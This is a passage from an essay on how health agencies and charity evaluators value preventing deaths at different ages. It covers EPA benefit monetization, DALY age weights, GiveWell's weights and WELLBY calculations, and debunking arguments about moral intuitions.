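In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, including the deaths prevented, because it said the estimates were too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that scientific panels had consistently supported the agency's methods, and that it still reports the costs to industry, which are also uncertain. Robinson, in *Ignoring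 lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, objects that leaving the benefits out creates a false sense that they are zero. She cites a limit on fine particles that the agency expected to cost about $590 million in 2032 and to prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year. When officials compare costs with benefits in money, they can easily treat preventing a death as worth nothing if it has no money value. This is a drawback of the change even for people who might welcome it because they dislike putting a price on life.

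### How much does an infant's death count?

Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study, which measures the harm done by illness and early death around the world, have also changed their minds about age. In the original DALY, a year of life counted for more or less depending on the age at which the person would live it:

> weight = 0.1658 × age × e^(−0.04 × age)

The researchers gave a year of life a weight of about 1.5 at age 25 and 0.7 at ages 5 and 70, reasoning that children and old people depend on young adults. They also discounted future years by 3 per cent a year.

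Plant, McGuire and Dupret of the Happier Lives Institute, which compares charities by their effects on well-being, note that the death of a 10-year-old counted as the worst under the earlier system. This result requires discounting as well as age weights. With age weights alone, a newborn's death would count as worse, because a newborn loses every year that a 10-year-old would lose and ten more. Discounting reduces the newborn's loss because the heavily weighted years of early adulthood are further away. The peak at ten therefore did not depend on the psychological connections that matter in McMahan's theory.

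According to GiveWell (2017), the researchers used both adjustments in their 2004 report but dropped them in 2010 to leave such moral judgments to policymakers. GiveWell had not seen policymakers explicitly make the adjustments. In practice, then, dropping the adjustments meant counting every year equally, which is also a moral judgment.

GiveWell sets its own weights, using the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year as its unit. In August 2019, it valued preventing the death of a child under five at 47 units and the death of someone older at 85. After the survey in Ghana and Kenya, it provisionally moved the two values closer together. It has since adopted values of 84 for a newborn, 134 for a five-year-old and 86 for a 40-year-old.

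The table compares these systems by setting the death of a 40-year-old at 1. The first two rows assume a life expectancy of 82.5 years at birth.

| | Newborn | Five-year-old | 40-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years lost, no adjustment | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Original DALY | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| GiveWell | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1 |

Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, decided to follow GiveWell's approach and count a young child's death from malaria as about 51 DALYs, compared with at least 84 in the Global Burden of Disease study.

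GiveWell's weights look more precise than any theory could justify. Millum, in *Putting a Number on the Harm of Death*, thinks gradualism is probably correct but argues that nobody can yet derive exact weights from it. McMahan's theory, for example, treats mental developments as important without specifying how much each should count. A fetus can probably feel pain from about 28 weeks. A child recognises herself in a mirror at about 18 months, feels embarrassment by two, and understands that she exists over time at three or later. The choice of weights matters a great deal because nearly 800,000 newborns died in their first week in sub-Saharan Africa alone in 2010.

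Plant and colleagues calculated how far such choices can change the ranking of charities. They compared the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy. Their unit is the WELLBY, a one-point improvement in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one year. They valued preventing a death as follows:

> years lost × (life satisfaction − neutral point) × discount for weak connection

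The neutral point is the level of satisfaction at which life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. The discount applies only on McMahan's account. For a five-year-old who would lose 65 happy years, the loss counts as 65 if people become fully connected to their futures at age five, 21 if at 15, and 12 if at 25.

The neutral point can matter even more. Suppose a child would live another 60 years if saved, with a life satisfaction of 4, and we apply no discount. Saving her is worth 240 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 0, and 60 if it is 3. If it is 5, saving her does 60 WELLBYs of harm.

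The Against Malaria Foundation did 1.3 times as much good per dollar as StrongMinds on the assumptions most favourable to bed nets, while StrongMinds did 12 times as much good as the Against Malaria Foundation on the least favourable. Bed nets did more good only on the life comparative account with a neutral point below 1. A small survey of 70 people in Ghana and Kenya put the neutral point at 0.56, and another of 75 people in Britain put it at about 2. A donor who accepts the life comparative account could therefore choose either charity, depending on which survey she believes.

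### Taboos, forgotten costs and vivid victims

Even if theory cannot determine the weights, a debunking argument gives a reason not to take them from ordinary intuitions. Such an argument is an attempt to show that people would have an intuition whether or not it was true, because it comes from something that has no bearing on its truth.

Some intuitions about deaths may reflect a taboo against weighing lives against money. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other needs, such as better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. People condemned the administrator if he refused the transplant. Even when he paid for it, they thought worse of him if he had taken a long time to decide. But when he had to choose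 between two sick boys, they thought better of him for taking his time.

Good equipment and good doctors also save patients, so Robert may be choosing between lives in both cases. If people condemn him for comparing lives with money but admire him for comparing one boy with another, their objection may depend on the mention of money. This is a reason to distrust flat refusals to compare lives with money, like those of the 38 per cent in Ghana and Kenya. Ten million dollars would give 10,000 poor families about a year's income each, and some of them would surely use it to keep a child alive.

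The objection to Robert could also be about respect. A man who thinks for a long time about how much money he would take to betray a friend is a poor friend, even if he decides against it. Similarly, we would not want Johnny's parents to consider what else $1 million could buy. But Robert is responsible for all the hospital's patients, and he can hardly respect the others if he refuses to consider what they would lose.

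People also forget opportunity costs when nobody mentions them. Shane Frederick and colleagues (2009), in *Opportunity Cost Neglect*, asked people whether they would buy a video for $14.99, and 75 per cent said they would. This fell to 55 per cent when the option of not buying it included a reminder that they could keep the money for other purchases, which they already knew. People who applaud an expensive rescue may be making the same mistake, and we could easily test this by telling them what else the money could do. But forgetting opportunity costs cannot explain why someone would still rescue Owen, the trapped miner, after learning that about five other miners will die as a result.

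Vivid descriptions of victims have a similar effect. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to complete a survey and then invited them to donate some of it. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43. Learning that millions of other people are hungry does not seem to weaken anyone's reason to feed Rokia.

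Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that feelings are an especially bad guide to large numbers. *Circular Altruism* (2008) considers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90 per cent chance of saving 500. Many people prefer the certainty. But if 500 people are in danger, the same choice can be described as one between 100 certain deaths and a 10 per cent chance of 500 deaths, and then the gamble looks better. Yudkowsky advises multiplying the number of lives by the probability of saving them. The gamble saves 450 people on average, so it is better however we describe it.

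The surveys have similar problems. In IDinsight's early pilots, making a vaccine thirty times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. The median respondent in Cropper and colleagues' survey treated saving six people in 25 years' time as equal to saving one person today. Some respondents who always chose to save people today said that better technology would make it easier to save people in the future, which was not what the researchers had asked. Anyone who would base policy on the public's view that saving one 20-year-old is worth as much as saving seven 60-year-olds should explain why the public's view about future deaths deserves less weight.

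### Does debunking prove too much?

The belief that death is worse the more good life it takes away is also an intuition, and its origin may be just as suspect. Cao and colleagues suggest that evolution could help explain the preference for saving the young, because the young have more opportunity to reproduce and parents gain by protecting their offspring. Natural selection would then have favoured this preference whether or not the young lose more by dying. Anyone who dismisses our horror at leaving the child in the pond because of its origin must explain why the intuition behind ranking deaths by years lost is more reliable.

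In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"* (2008), Yudkowsky accepts that moral reasoning has to start from intuitions and proposes using some to correct others. His proposal requires a way to decide which to keep.

A sensible test of an intuition is whether people still hold it when they have time to think, know what they would have to give up and have nobody to impress. The belief that more good life is better does well on this test, because people who calmly consider their own futures usually want long lives and will give up money and pleasure for them. But these choices concern one person's years, so they do not support adding up different people's gains. Someone who dismisses Scanlon's judgment about Jones as mere feeling therefore needs an argument for her own belief that enough tooth caps can outweigh an appendix operation.

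The philosopher Selim Berker also points out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that an intuition isn't discredited by the feature of a case it responds to unless that feature is morally irrelevant, which no experiment can show. Pummer's live video example gives good reason to think vividness is irrelevant. Whether causing a death is morally different from failing to prevent one is much more controversial, and finding out which part of the brain we use to make the distinction would not settle it.

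### Which reactions survive the evidence?

The preference for saving the young over the old is fairly robust. Cropper and colleagues' respondents chose between programmes that cost the same, so they did not have to trade lives for money or imagine what else the money could buy. They heard numbers and ages, with no names or photographs. Old people shared the preference, and so did people in very different countries. The evidence supports the direction of the preference much better than any particular exchange rate between young and old lives, because that rate varies widely between surveys.

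The surveys also partly support McMahan's distinction between killing and saving. Goodwin and Landy found that people see the young and the old as more equal in their right not to be killed than in their claim to be saved, though not completely equal. If the belief that killings are equally wrong were only a taboo on ranking lives, the same people probably wouldn't rank lives so readily when deciding whom to save.

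This may help explain the anger over Clear Skies. The agency's figures implied that one person under 70 was worth only 1.6 people over 70, a much weaker preference for the young than Cropper and colleagues had found. But air pollution kills people, so the protesters may have been defending an equal right not to be killed. Pricing deaths is unlikely to have angered them by itself, because agencies had been doing so for years (Herz Roiphe 2010). People may also be willing to rank lives when they must choose between them, but object when an official publishes one price for the young and another for the old.

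The evidence does not settle whether an infant's death is worse than an older child's, and neither McMahan nor Bradley can claim clear public support. The best evidence for gradualism concerns the very beginning of life. GiveWell cites an online survey by Julian Jamison in which people valued adult women 1.5 to 2 times as much as fetuses and babies up to a week old, but about the same as one-year-olds. Even this evidence is weak, because roughly 40 per cent of participants gave no answer.

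Another reason to consult aid recipients, whether or not they are right, is that they have to live with the results. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences as a case study in shifting power* suggests that consulting them may make GiveWell one of the world's most democratic private foundations. GiveWell says that how far to defer to the respondents depends partly on whether one accepts their moral reasons and whether they know more than others about what improves their lives. A community's wishes are a good reason to choose one programme over another when its members bear the risks. But they are less decisive about how much an infant's death should count, since infants cannot take part in the survey.

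The reaction to the child in the pond is harder to assess. The experiment with Rokia shows that vivid victims attract more money, but it did not test whether people think it would be wrong to let her die to save two others. A fair test would be to ask the public about the two named children in a hospital abroad, whose rescue is as certain as hers.
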